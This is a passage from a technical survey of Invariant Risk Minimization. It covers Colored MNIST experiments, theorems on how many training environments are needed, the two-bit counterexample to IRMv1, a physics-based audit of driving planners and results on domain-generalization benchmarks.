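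Choosing $\lambda$ is also awkward, because the spurious feature still helps in the training environments, so validation images from them favour a small $\lambda$. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) instead selects the model with the best accuracy on validation data distributed like the test environment, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* acknowledges "peeking at test-domain performance" to choose its ranges. Results obtained this way show that a good setting exists, but not that an engineer without labelled data from the new environment would find it. One alternative is to set aside a training environment to choose $\lambda$, as Arjovsky and colleagues did in their synthetic experiments.

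### Results on synthetic data

Those experiments expanded $X_1$ and $X_2$ into ten causes and ten effects of the target. In some versions a hidden confounder affected all the variables, and in some the data contained only scrambled mixtures of the causes and effects. With 1,000 examples from each of three environments, IRM estimated the weights more accurately than ERM and ICP in all eight versions. ICP rejected most variables, so it gave little weight to effects but also missed causes.

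The scrambling was linear, however, whereas a camera's is nonlinear. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) passes a two-variable version of the problem through a random neural network before giving it to each method. The target equals $X_1$ exactly, and $X_2$ is far noisier in the test environment than in training. IRM's mean squared error rose from 0.08 in training to 150 in testing. The test error was 221 for ERM and 28 for the paper's own method. All three did much worse than always predicting zero, which would give an error of about 1.

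ERM and IRM both had zero test error when the inputs were unscrambled or linearly scrambled. In these cases $X_1$ already predicted the target perfectly, so using $X_2$ could not improve ERM's fit. A useful test of IRM therefore needs a spurious feature that predicts the target better than the stable one does in training.

### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues built such a test from MNIST, a standard collection of small grayscale images of handwritten digits. They made each example as follows:

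1. Give the digits 0 to 4 the label 0 and the digits 5 to 9 the label 1.
2. Flip the label with a probability of 25%. The result is the final label, which the model has to predict.
3. Colour the digit red if the final label is 1 and green if it is 0, but use the other colour with a probability that depends on the environment.

Colour doesn't match the final label 20% of the time in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in testing. A model that used only shape could be right 75% of the time in all three environments. A model that used only colour would be right 85% of the time in training, averaged over the two environments, and 10% in testing. Without the flipped labels in step 2, shape would predict the label perfectly, and a model trained with ERM would gain little from using colour.

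The researchers trained each model ten times and reported the mean accuracy and standard deviation:

| Model | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
| IRM | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
| ERM on grayscale images | 73.5 ± 0.2 | 73.0 ± 0.4 |
| Ideal model using only shape | 75 | 75 |

ERM's training accuracy is higher than any rule based on colour and digit could achieve on new images from the training environments, so the network probably memorized some of the flipped labels. Otherwise, the network behaved much as theory predicts. Kamath and colleagues calculate that, with unlimited data, ERM would follow colour whenever colour and shape disagree, while IRM would ignore colour.

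The drop in accuracy from training to testing gives a rough estimate of how much each model relied on colour. A model that followed colour on every image would lose 75 points, and one that followed colour on some share of the images and shape on the rest would lose that share of 75 points. By this estimate, ERM, which lost 70.3 points, followed colour on 94% of images, and IRM, which lost 3.9 points, did so on 5%. Some of IRM's drop may be ordinary overfitting, since the grayscale model lost half a point even though its images had no colour.

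Arjovsky and colleagues also compared how often the label was 1 in each environment for each value of the network's output. These frequencies would match across environments if the predictor were perfectly invariant. IRM's frequencies came closer to matching than ERM's but differed at extreme outputs, which the researchers attribute to having few images there.

IRM's results vary a lot between runs. When Ahuja and colleagues repeated the experiment, ERM scored 10.45% in testing, while IRM averaged 62.75% with a standard deviation of 9.59 points. On a similar dataset of clothing images, IRM averaged 55.25% with a standard deviation of 12.42 points. Training for the worst environment reached only 15.24% on the digits, as expected from the proof about weighted averages.

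### Naming the unstable feature

The results show that ERM relied on an unstable feature and that IRM mostly did not. We know this feature was colour because the researchers coloured the digits. If the images had come from three schools, differences in pens, scanners or the position of the digit on the page could have produced the same accuracies.

Comparing the ERM model with the grayscale model ties the failure to colour. The two differ only in the colour of their images, and the grayscale model's accuracy hardly drops in testing. This comparison does not involve IRM, but it requires someone to suspect colour and know how to remove it.

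IRM also trains a new network without explaining the old one. Engineers who want to know why their detector misses trucks would learn only that a detector trained with IRM misses fewer. They could run both detectors on the same images and sort the images on which the two disagree by scene attributes. On the Colored MNIST test images, most of the disagreements would be on digits whose colour and shape suggest different labels. In street scenes, attributes occur together, so the sorting would only suggest which attributes to test by intervention.

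Measuring how strongly a model's output correlates with a suspected feature is easier, and Ahuja and colleagues did this for colour. Their version of IRM gives each environment its own classifier, alternates training between the classifiers, and averages their outputs. On the clothing images, the model's training accuracy swung between about 88%, when its output correlated strongly with colour, and 75%, when the correlation was close to zero. They stopped training when accuracy was at a low point. But on the Colored MNIST training images, even a perfect shape classifier's output would have a correlation of about 0.35 with colour, because both correlate with the label.

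The method in *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* learns ten hidden variables from which it can generate images. Changing one variable altered the shape of a digit but not its colour, and changing another altered only the colour. A person still had to look at the images to see what each variable controlled. The test shows how the generated images depend on the variables, but not which variables an existing classifier uses.

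In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026), one of IRM's creators, calls the evidence that it improves on ERM "limited". He argues that this is partly because a label carries only a few bits of information and reveals little about how the classifier reached it. He hopes for more from language models that write out their reasoning. If a model writes that it answered "waterbird" because it saw water, the written reasoning identifies the spurious feature, provided that it is faithful to what the model computed.

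### Whether the image causes the label

In the theory behind IRM, a predictor that is invariant across all allowed environments uses only the direct causes of the target. Researchers disagree about whether images cause their labels or labels cause the images.

On the anticausal view, the label causes the image, so a classifier predicts a cause from its effect. *Robust Learning via Cause-Effect Models* (2011) gives the example of a person whose intention to write a 7 causes the hand movements that produce the image. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) extends this to photographs, where objects, backgrounds, lighting and camera settings all cause the pixels. *Discovering Causal Signals in Images* (2016) reports that an object's features are consistently related to anticausal features, meaning those that the object's presence causes.

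Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018) explain why causal direction matters in *Generalization in anti-causal learning*. As in ICP, the relation from cause to effect should stay the same when the cause becomes more or less common, but the reverse relation generally does not. They conclude that image classifiers are not generally guaranteed to work outside their training conditions, although many do well when those conditions stay the same. They propose using the causal direction instead, for example by rendering objects from many angles until one rendering matches the photograph.

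Arjovsky and colleagues present the causal view in a fictional conversation between two students, Eric and Irma. Eric points out that most image labels come from people naming what they see, so the image causes the label. If annotators everywhere label in the same way, this relation is stable, and ERM should work well given enough varied data and a large enough network. Irma replies that some labels do not depend on the image. The label for an X-ray, for example, may come from a biopsy of the patient's tumour.

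These views partly describe different processes. *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment for feature representations learned by deep models* (2020) acknowledges that looking at a picture causes a person to call it a cow, but models how the cow produced the pixels.

*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* proposes that hidden properties of the scene cause both the image and the label. If the label records those properties almost perfectly, it can be treated as a substitute for them, and the anticausal view, in which the label causes the image, is approximately right. The causal view, in which the image causes the label, is approximately right if the image records the properties almost perfectly.

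The paper cites some evidence against a purely causal view. Unlabeled images often improve classifiers. They generally should not help if images cause labels, because the distribution of a cause carries no information about the mechanism that produces its effect. A common cause of images and labels could explain this just as well as the anticausal view. The paper's other objection, that trained classifiers are unstable and easy to fool, is weaker because Eric's argument concerns the true relation between images and labels, which a network trained on limited data may not have learned.

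Colored MNIST is consistent with either the digit causing the label or the label causing the digit. Arjovsky and colleagues generated the label from the digit and the colour from the label. In their simplified version, Kamath and colleagues generate the label first, then both digit and colour from it. *Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning* (2025) also treats the label as the cause, though it swaps the usual meanings of "causal" and "anticausal" learning. If the two labels are equally common, both procedures give the same distribution of digits, labels and colours, so it is impossible to tell from the data which one was used.

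The recipes give different results when one kind of example is more common in a new environment. Suppose the digit determines the label, as in the original recipe, and 90% of the new environment's digits are 5 to 9. Among those digits, 75% still have the label 1, so shape remains invariant. Now suppose the label is generated first and the digit is generated from it, and 90% of the labels are 1. The share of digits 5 to 9 with the label 1 rises from 75% to 96%, and IRM would treat shape as unstable.

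An engineer could fix the second case by weighting the examples so that both labels are equally common in every environment. In the first case, the same weighting would lower the share from 75% to 56% and make a stable feature look unstable. The engineer therefore has to find out how the labels were produced. Annotators who draw boxes on photographs work from the image, whereas a simulator places the truck in the scene and then renders the image.

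## Checking that the environments differ enough

IRM can reject a feature only if its relation to the label varies between the training environments. Splitting a dataset randomly in half doesn't help because, as Arjovsky and colleagues note, both halves follow the same distribution. Splitting it by a recorded variable creates differences, but the wrong variable can destroy the relation that should stay fixed. For example, if digit images were split by whether a shape-based classifier labels them correctly, predictions from shape would always be right in one environment and always wrong in the other. Engineers therefore need to know before training how many environments to collect and how much these must differ.

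### How many environments the theory asks for

For linear models, Theorem 9 of Arjovsky and colleagues gives a number. The target is a weighted sum of hidden stable variables plus independent noise. The $d$ inputs are linear mixtures of the stable variables and of others, which may correlate with the noise. Suppose training finds a linear representation of rank $r$, meaning that it keeps $r$ independent quantities from the inputs, and one classifier is optimal on it in every training environment. The same predictor is then invariant in every other allowed environment too, if the training environments are varied enough and number at least

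$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

With 10 inputs, a rank-5 representation requires 10 − 5 + 2 = 7 environments, and a rank-1 representation requires 10 − 1 + 10 = 19. (The theorem assumes strictly more than these numbers, so at least 8 and 20.) The higher rank needs fewer environments because the representation must satisfy five equations in each environment instead of one, and is less likely to satisfy them all by coincidence.

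"Varied enough" means roughly that each environment rules out some predictors that the others allow. Almost every (in the mathematical sense) set of environments meets this condition, but two cities with similar traffic and the same cameras may come so close to violating it that the second city adds little.

The formula is hard to use in advance because the rank is a property of the trained model. Rosenfeld and colleagues also object that nothing ties the rank to IRM's objective, so the theorem guarantees little about the solution IRM finds. They analyse a model in which the required number depends only on how many unstable features there are:

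$$y = \pm 1, \qquad z_c \sim \mathcal N(y\mu_c,\, \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal N(y\mu_e,\, \sigma_e^2 I), \qquad x = f(z_c, z_e)$$

The label $y$ is 1 with a fixed probability and −1 otherwise. The invariant features $z_c$, such as an animal's shape, have the same distribution for a given label in every environment. The environmental features $z_e$, such as the landscape, have a mean and variance that depend on the environment. The function $f$ combines both into the input $x$ without losing information. Each environment has unlimited data, so small samples cannot explain a failure.

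Let $d_e$ be the number of environmental features and $E$ the number of training environments. If $f$ is linear and $E > d_e$, then under mild conditions every useful linear predictor that satisfies IRM's constraint ignores the environmental features. If $E \le d_e$ and no environment's mean is a combination of the others, the optimal predictor under IRM's objective relies on the environmental features. With 10 inputs, this result requires 6 environments when five features are environmental and 10 when nine are, while Theorem 9 requires 7 and 19. This result also shows that IRM fails with fewer environments, whereas Theorem 9 gives only a sufficient number.

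An invented example with two environmental features shows why. These are their averages for cows, with the opposite sign for camels. Each feature has variance 1:

| | Greenness | Cloud cover | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Country B | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Country C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

With data from A and B alone, greenness and cloud cover each fail the invariance test, but their sum passes because it averages 4 for cows and −4 for camels in both countries. A classifier that uses only the sum is right 99.8% of the time. If one that uses the animal's shape is right 84% of the time, IRM's objective favors including the sum. In a new country where both features reverse, the sum-only classifier would be right 0.2% of the time. Adding country C solves the problem, since no weighted sum of the two features behaves the same way in all three countries.

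Choosing among measured features can require fewer environments than building new features from them. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, state a condition for linear models that is much like Patel's descendant activation. Every set of features that contains a harmful spurious one must have different best coefficients in at least two environments. Countries A and B meet this condition, because the coefficients on greenness and cloud cover are in the ratio 3 to 1 in A and 1 to 3 in B. A search over measured features could therefore reject both features with only these two countries. IRM needs the third country because it can add the two features together.

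Rosenfeld and colleagues tested the threshold in a simulation with three invariant and six environmental features. The invariant features allowed 71.9% accuracy, and the environmental ones allowed 99.8% until the researchers reversed the environmental features' relation to the label. After the reversal, IRM did about as badly as ERM with up to six environments, apart from an occasional success at exactly six. With more than six, it performed much like the ideal predictor, but it often collapsed to the ERM solution unless the researchers carefully tuned the penalty weight and learning rate.

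*Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023) describes another method for the same kind of data that needs only two environments, provided that the variance of the environmental features differs between them. If the linear mixing is $x = Az_c + Bz_e$, the inputs with a given label have covariance $\sigma_c^2 AA^\top + \sigma_e^2 BB^\top$. Subtracting one environment's covariance matrix from the other's cancels the invariant features' contribution and leaves a multiple of $BB^\top$, from which the directions to discard can be found.

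In *Iterative Feature Matching*, Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) let the environmental covariances vary more freely. They prove that IRM can still fail with $d_e$ or fewer environments, while the number their own method needs grows only logarithmically with $d_e$. They also mention a method that needs a constant number, but call it extremely brittle. All these reductions in the number of environments rely on an assumption that IRM does not make, that the invariant features have the same distribution for a given label in every environment. A school whose pupils write more 7s than 5s would violate it, even if the relation from digit to label were unchanged.

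### Nonlinear models

Cameras mix features nonlinearly, and Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a more worrying result for nonlinear $f$. A predictor can look invariant in training but behave like ERM elsewhere. To construct one, they draw a ball in the space of environmental features around the average for each label in each training environment. The predictor uses only the invariant features inside the balls and all features outside them, as ERM would.

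In many dimensions, such balls can hold nearly all the training data. With 100 environmental features of variance 1, a radius of 14.1 leaves out at most about four examples in a million. IRM's penalty shrinks with the square of the share left out, so it is nearly the same for this predictor as for the ideal one. Suppose there are five training environments, and a new environment's averages lie at least 44 units from those of each training environment. More than 99.9% of the new examples then fall outside the balls, where the predictor matches ERM. If the new environment also reverses the environmental features strongly enough, the error rate exceeds 97%.

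The theorem shows that such a predictor would satisfy IRM's objective, but not that training would find it. Training seems unlikely to produce a network with a sharp boundary around each city. The theorem still suggests that, with a nonlinear model, the training environments should roughly cover the conditions the model will meet. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that we could then expect ERM to do just as well.

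Colored MNIST, where IRM clearly beat ERM, does not quite fit that last claim. Its test environment reverses the relation between colour and label, but every combination of digit and colour already occurs in training. So no single test image is far from the training data, even though the test environment as a whole is very different.

### Why two environments were enough for Colored MNIST

The images in that experiment have 392 inputs, so the formula in Theorem 9 would require 783 environments at rank 1, but the experiment used two. The theorem does not cover neural networks, and Arjovsky and colleagues themselves call it pessimistic. They suspect that in many problems, only a representation that isolates the stable features can give matching predictions in two different environments.

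Colored MNIST is simple enough to check this by hand. If the network can read shape and colour, there are four kinds of image. The rates at which colour and shape match the label imply these shares of images with label 1:

| Label suggested by shape | Colour | First environment | Second environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | 92% | 96% |
| 1 | Green | 43% | 25% |
| 0 | Red | 57% | 75% |
| 0 | Green | 8% | 4% |

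A representation can group these four kinds in 15 ways, by keeping them apart or merging some or all of them. IRM's full constraint requires each group to have the same share of label 1 in both environments. Only three groupings meet this constraint. One puts all the images together and another sorts them by whether shape and colour agree, but every group in both has a 50% share, so neither grouping helps predict the label. The third sorts by shape, with shares of 75% and 25%. Two environments are enough here because there is only one spurious feature, it has only two values, and its reliability differs between the two environments.

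If colour had mismatched the label 15% of the time in both environments, all 15 groupings would have passed, and IRM would not have penalised relying on colour.

### How much the environments must differ

When the environments differ, but not by much, the amount of data matters. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure the difference with a separation parameter, $\gamma$. Among examples with the same stable features, they average each spurious feature within each environment. The gap between the highest and lowest average shows how far the environments move that feature. They take the largest gap over all spurious features, and $\gamma$ is the root mean square of these largest gaps over the possible values of the stable features.

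In their main linear model, if the spurious features relate to the label in the same way everywhere, $\gamma$ is zero and the environments have identical distributions. No amount of data then identifies the stable features. Otherwise, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

$$\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal E|\,\gamma^2}$$

where $k$ of the $d$ dimensions are stable and $|\mathcal E|$ is the number of environments. Take 10 features, of which five are stable, and ten cities. The formula gives 2.5 divided by $\gamma^2$, which is 10 when $\gamma$ is 0.5, 40 when it is 0.25 and 1,000 when it is 0.05. An unknown constant multiplies these figures, so only their ratios mean anything. If 500 pictures per city are enough at 0.5, the engineers need 2,000 at 0.25 and 50,000 at 0.05. The square arises because the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so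 detecting half the difference takes four times the data. Ten more cities that differ just as much would halve the number of pictures needed per city but leave the total unchanged.

Cities with very different weather but identical roadside signs would have a large $\gamma$, but comparing them could not reveal whether a model depends on signs. The formula therefore also assumes that the environments vary in every spurious direction, which requires at least $d - k + 1$ environments, the same threshold that Rosenfeld and colleagues found.

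In synthetic tests, Zhou and colleagues raised $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6, and the share of stable features among those selected rose from 20% to 100%. Four of the 20 features were stable in the default setting, so random selection would also give 20% on average. That setting had only four environments, fewer than the 17 that the formula's assumption requires. The method could still succeed, probably because it only had to select features, not separate mixtures of them.

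Their image experiments are weaker evidence. On a version of Colored MNIST, IRM's accuracy on its worst group of images rose from 61% at $\gamma = 0$ to 84% at $\gamma = 0.8$. But the accuracy of ERM, which doesn't use the environments, also rose, from 54% to 76%. IRM's lead barely changed, so most of the gain must have come from something other than a better test of invariance. In the tests on faces and birds, the "low diversity" setting had a strong spurious correlation in every environment and the "high diversity" setting had none. These tests therefore compare a biased dataset with an unbiased one, and provide little evidence about differences between environments.

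### A check before training

Zhou and colleagues propose a diagnostic that engineers can run before any invariance training:

1. Train an ordinary network with ERM.
2. For each feature in its last hidden layer, compute the correlation with the label separately in each environment.
3. Subtract the lowest of these correlations from the highest.
4. Take the median of the differences over all features.

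The result was between 0.12 and 0.22 in their three low-diversity settings and between 0.38 and 0.45 in the high-diversity ones, where IRM also did better on its worst group. If the result is small, they recommend collecting more varied environments before more pictures of the same kind.

They give no cut-off for "small". The value of 0.12 came from Colored MNIST environments with no difference in colour, so a value above zero doesn't necessarily mean that the environments differ. Engineers could shuffle the environment labels and repeat the calculation to see what values chance alone produces. The median is also a questionable choice. If only 10 of 100 features vary, and those 10 encode the background, the median stays low even though the environments expose the problem. Engineers could also check the largest differences.

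When scene attributes are recorded, comparing them directly is simpler. If 80% of cows stand on grass in 1,000 pictures from one country and 90% do in 1,000 from another, the ten-point difference has a standard error of about 1.6 points and is clearly real. With only 50 pictures from each country, the standard error is about 7 points, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

### When the answer exists but is too hard to compute

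Even when environments contain enough information to identify the stable features, finding those features can be impractical. Gu and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any set of features has the same nonzero coefficients in two environments. No algorithm can do this quickly in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The result holds for linear models with exactly known covariances, so more data would not help. It also holds when only one set of features qualifies.

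Zhou and colleagues reach a related result by assuming that a certain statistical problem is hard. In that problem, a few variables hidden among many jointly predict the target. They add one spurious variable whose relation to the target changes between environments. Exhaustive search can find the stable combination from a manageable number of examples, but it takes exponential time. Any fast algorithm that came close to finding it would also solve the original problem. The construction needs only two environments.

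They assume this hardness rather than derive it from established conjectures. The hard part of the construction is finding the stable signal, while the spurious variable is easy to find because its covariance with the target visibly changes. In their synthetic tests, which do not implement this construction, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search.

Both results concern worst cases. An engineer with 20 scene attributes can still test every subset, so the hardness matters mainly for someone searching thousands of learned features.

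### Correlations that hold in every environment

Suppose drivers in every recorded city brake near mailboxes, perhaps because mailboxes stand near junctions. A driving model trained on these recordings may learn to brake for mailboxes, and comparing the cities will not reveal the error. Here $\gamma$ is zero, and the case resembles that of the trucks that drive only at night. The correlation does no harm until the model encounters a mailbox on an open road. To find the problem earlier, engineers have to create scenes that break the correlation or use knowledge from outside the data.

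*CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) uses physics as the outside knowledge. It audits driving planners, networks that learn to turn camera images into a planned path by imitating human drivers. The planner keeps a separate internal description of each object it detects. The audit deletes one description at a time, reruns the planning step and measures how far the path moves. Dividing each object's path change by the largest in the scene gives the object an influence $\tilde I$ between 0 and 1.

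This is an intervention on the planner, so it shows what the planner reacts to. To judge whether it should react, the audit computes a physical plausibility for each object:

$$\rho = c \cdot \max(\pi, \tau) \cdot \omega$$

Here $c$ is the detector's confidence, $\pi$ is the object's overlap with the corridor the car will drive through, and $\tau$ rises towards 1 as a collision gets closer in time. The weight $\omega$ depends on the type of object and can be higher for pedestrians. The audit score is $\tilde I(1-\rho)$, increased if the influence varies between environments. The audit flags an object as a spurious dependency if its score is above 0.5 and its plausibility is below 0.6.

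Guo and colleagues first tested the audit on 400 artificial scenes in sun, rain and darkness. They wrote a simple planner that brakes for real hazards but also for mailboxes in all three conditions and for billboards in sunshine. The average mailbox had an influence of 0.84 and a plausibility of 0.06, giving a score of 0.84 × (1 − 0.06) = 0.79. The average vehicle in or entering the car's path had an influence of 0.76, but its plausibility of 0.78 kept its score low.

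In the results, precision is the share of flagged objects that really were spurious dependencies, recall is the share of spurious dependencies that the method flagged, and F1 combines the two:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence only | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Physics only | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| Invariance only | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Combined audit | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

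Testing influence alone also flagged real hazards, and testing physics alone flagged trees that the planner ignored. The invariance test missed the mailboxes because the planner braked for them in all conditions. It also flagged pedestrians because the planner was more careful around them at night, as it should be. This test checked whether the planner's reactions were stable, rather than whether a feature's relation to the label was stable, so its poor score doesn't show how well ICP or IRM would work.

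The audit's own score overstates how well the audit works, because the artificial planner's real hazards are objects in or entering the car's path, and the plausibility formula tests for the same thing.

The researchers then audited SparseDrive, a published planner, on 81 frames of real driving with 4,016 detected objects. Deleting a physically relevant object changed the planned path by an average of 4.6% of its length, about 9.5 times the 0.5% change from deleting an irrelevant one. But deleting the most influential irrelevant object in each frame changed the path by 4.8% on average, about as much as deleting a typical relevant object. Guo and colleagues conclude that the planner's reliance on irrelevant objects is occasionally severe. This somewhat exaggerates the problem, because they compare the largest effect among dozens of irrelevant objects with the average effect of relevant ones.

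Removing the flagged objects, about 1.6 per frame, increased the average distance from the human driver's path from 0.89 to 0.96 metres. The researchers take the small change as evidence that this distance, which depends mostly on the car's own motion, is a poor measure of what a planner relies on. It is also possible that some of the flagged objects were useful, but the real frames have no correct answers to check this against.

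The audit relies on the detector's estimates of position, speed, type and confidence, so it can fail to protect real hazards from being flagged. For example, the detector may report a car in the planner's own lane with a confidence of 0.3. With a type weight of 1, the car's plausibility is at most 0.3. If the car is also the most influential object in the scene, its score is at least 0.7, and the audit flags it.

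The formula also counts an object as relevant only if the car might hit it. A parked van beside the road may hide a child, and a human driver would slow down for it, but the audit could count that caution as spurious. The audit also cannot find a shortcut that relies slightly on each of many objects, or one that involves something the detector does not report. Guo and colleagues open with a planner that brakes near a particular building façade. Their test on SparseDrive would have missed this shortcut because they deleted only detected objects, such as vehicles and pedestrians.

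## When invariance training picks the wrong feature

IRM can rely on a spurious feature even when the training environments differ enough to expose it. Kamath and colleagues show how this happens in a simplified version of Colored MNIST that has only two inputs and can be solved by hand.

### The two-bit example

The label $Y$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and both inputs also take these two values. The stable bit $X_1$ stands for a digit's shape and disagrees with the label 10% of the time in every environment. The unstable bit $X_2$ stands for the digit's colour and disagrees with the label 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% in testing. The loss is half the squared error. The calculation uses exact probabilities, so a shortage of data cannot explain the results.

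Kamath and colleagues compare ERM with two forms of IRM. Exact IRM requires that no classifier of any kind can improve on the predictor's outputs in any training environment. The linear form requires only that multiplying all the outputs by the same number would not reduce the error. IRMv1, the practical version of IRM, turns this weaker requirement into a penalty.

| | Output when both bits are 1 | Output when only the stable bit is 1 | Training losses | Test loss |
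|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Exact IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Linear form of IRM | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 |

Reversing both bits reverses the sign of the output. (The paper gives ERM's test loss as 0.28, but the outputs it lists work out to 0.30. The ranking is the same either way.)

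The linear form does worse than ERM, the method it is supposed to improve on. It puts a weight of 0.33 on the unstable bit, compared with 0.25 for ERM, even though the stable bit predicts better in both training environments.

### How the bad solution passes the check

Write the predictor as $w_1X_1 + w_2X_2$. Let $a$ be the average of $X_1Y$, which is 0.8 everywhere, and $b$ the average of $X_2Y$, which is 0.6 in one training environment and 0.5 in the other. Rescaling the outputs cannot reduce the error if

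$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2ab\,w_1w_2 = a\,w_1 + b\,w_2$$

This can hold for two different values of $b$ only if the terms containing $b$ cancel, which means that $2a\,w_1w_2 = w_2$. One way to satisfy this is $w_2 = 0$, which leaves exact IRM's predictor and the one that always outputs zero. The other way is

$$w_1 = \frac{1}{2a} = 0.625, \qquad w_2 = \pm\sqrt{\frac12 - \frac{1}{4a^2}} = \pm 0.331$$

The solution with the plus sign passes the check in every environment, because $b$ no longer appears in the conditions. It also has a lower training loss than exact IRM's predictor, so it is the linear form's predictor. Adding environments doesn't help unless the unstable bit's average rate of disagreement rises to at least 29%.

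The check misses errors in the predictor's individual outputs. When both bits are 1, the predictor outputs 0.956, but the average label is 0.946 in the first environment and 0.929 in the second, so the output is too high. When only the stable bit is 1, the predictor outputs 0.294, but the average labels are 0.385 and 0.5, so the output is too low. Shrinking all the outputs would reduce the error in the first case and increase it in the second, and the two effects cancel exactly. The full constraint lets a classifier correct each output separately, so it rejects this predictor.

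The extra solutions exist only if the stable bit disagrees with the label less than 14.6% of the time (or more than 85.4%). In the original Colored MNIST it disagrees 25% of the time, so the problem did not arise there. With logistic loss, which is more common for classifiers, the threshold is 7.7%. Many real image tasks probably fall below this threshold, since shape often identifies an object more than 92% of the time.

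Increasing IRMv1's penalty weight makes the solution rely more on the unstable bit, because the solution moves smoothly from ERM's predictor to the linear form's predictor as the weight grows from zero.

### The damage is in the confidence

All three trained predictors give the same yes-or-no answers. Whenever the bits disagree, each follows the stable bit, so each is right 90% of the time in the test environment. They differ in their confidence. An output of $f$ corresponds to a probability of $(1+f)/2$ that the label is 1, which gives these probabilities that the stable bit is right:

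| | Bits agree (18% of test cases) | Bits disagree (82% of test cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual frequency in testing | 50% | 99% |
| ERM | 97% | 72% |
| Exact IRM | 90% | 90% |
| Linear form of IRM | 98% | 65% |

Testing only accuracy would not reveal this, but it matters because many systems act on confidence. If a car ignored detections with less than 70% confidence, it would ignore the linear form's answers in 82% of cases, even though those answers are almost always right.

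Kamath and colleagues also trained neural networks on Colored MNIST. Arjovsky and colleagues had picked IRM's settings for their experiment partly by test accuracy, so Kamath and colleagues instead compared 100 runs with random settings. With the original rates of disagreement, IRMv1 clearly beat ERM. With the rates from the two-bit example, the methods had about the same test loss. For either method, the run with the best training objective was about as bad as always predicting zero. These results were less extreme than the theory, in which IRMv1 does worse than ERM. IRMv1's disadvantage was clearer in a network that processed shape and colour separately.

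### Unequal noise and small samples

Exact IRM can also lead to the wrong feature. It requires the average label for each output to be the same in every environment, but the error can still vary, for example because some environments are noisier. This variation is harmless as long as the same invariant predictor has the lowest error in every environment.

Kamath and colleagues construct a case in which invariance training picks the wrong feature. There are two features, each equal to −1, 0 or 1. Given either feature, the average label is 0.3 times its value. The first feature is zero a third of the time in every environment, while the second is almost never zero in some environments and almost always zero in others. No useful combination of the two is invariant, so IRM has to use one or the other. The first gives a loss of 0.47 everywhere, and the second gives between 0.455 and 0.5, depending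 on how often it is zero. IRM therefore chooses the second feature if it is zero less than a third of the time in the training environments. In environments where that feature is almost always zero, the predictor is barely better than a constant. A number plate could cause the same problem, because it identifies a vehicle reliably in every city except when snow covers it.

Small samples cause a different failure. Suppose the stable bit differs from the label 25% of the time in three environments, and the unstable bit 10%, 20% and 30%. Both forms of IRM then find the right predictor. Kamath and colleagues changed the stable bit's rates to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, and the unstable bit's rates by similar amounts, to imitate sampling error. The linear form returned the predictor that always outputs zero, because no useful predictor satisfied the equations exactly. Errors of this size are normal,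 since a rate of 25% estimated from 7,500 images has a standard error of half a percentage point.

IRMv1 tolerates such errors while its penalty weight is moderate, but its solution abruptly switches to zero as the weight grows. Kamath and colleagues suggest allowing classifiers that are close to the best one in each environment, but leave open how to train a network this way.

### What benchmarks have found

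*Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, 2021), co-written by three of IRM's creators, proposed a set of small problems with known answers. The first is a regression whose inputs include both causes and effects of the target, like the earlier example in which $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$. In the second, the animal determines whether the label is "cow" or "camel", but the background's signal is 100 times stronger. In the third, the stable features separate two classes by a narrow margin, while the unstable ones separate them by a wide margin, but in a different direction in each environment.

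Each problem had five stable features, five unstable ones and three environments with 10,000 examples each. In the test data, the researchers shuffled the unstable features among the examples to make them useless. They also trained an "oracle" on data with shuffled unstable features, to show what was achievable. ANDMask, another invariance method, updates a weight only if most environments agree on the direction. These are the errors averaged over the three environments:

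| | Regression (mean squared error) | Cows and camels (error rate) | Narrow margin (error rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 13.4 | 42% | 48% |
| IRMv1 | 11.2 | 45% | 49% |
| ANDMask | 10.6 | 44% | 34% |
| Oracle | 10.4 | 0% | 0% |

IRMv1 came close to the oracle only on the regression. Its failure on the third problem fits the theory that IRM needs more environments than there are unstable features. When Aubin and colleagues increased the number of environments to about six, IRMv1 approached the best possible result, even when they scrambled the inputs. On the cow-and-camel problem, a model with enough inputs can classify every training example correctly from the background alone, and IRM's penalty may not rule out such a model. Tuning may also have contributed to the poor results, because the researchers chose settings using validation data in which the unstable features still predicted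 the target.

Larger comparisons were also discouraging. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a benchmark that tests how well models work in new environments. According to Kamath and colleagues, ERM with current networks and data augmentation performed as well as the best specialized methods.

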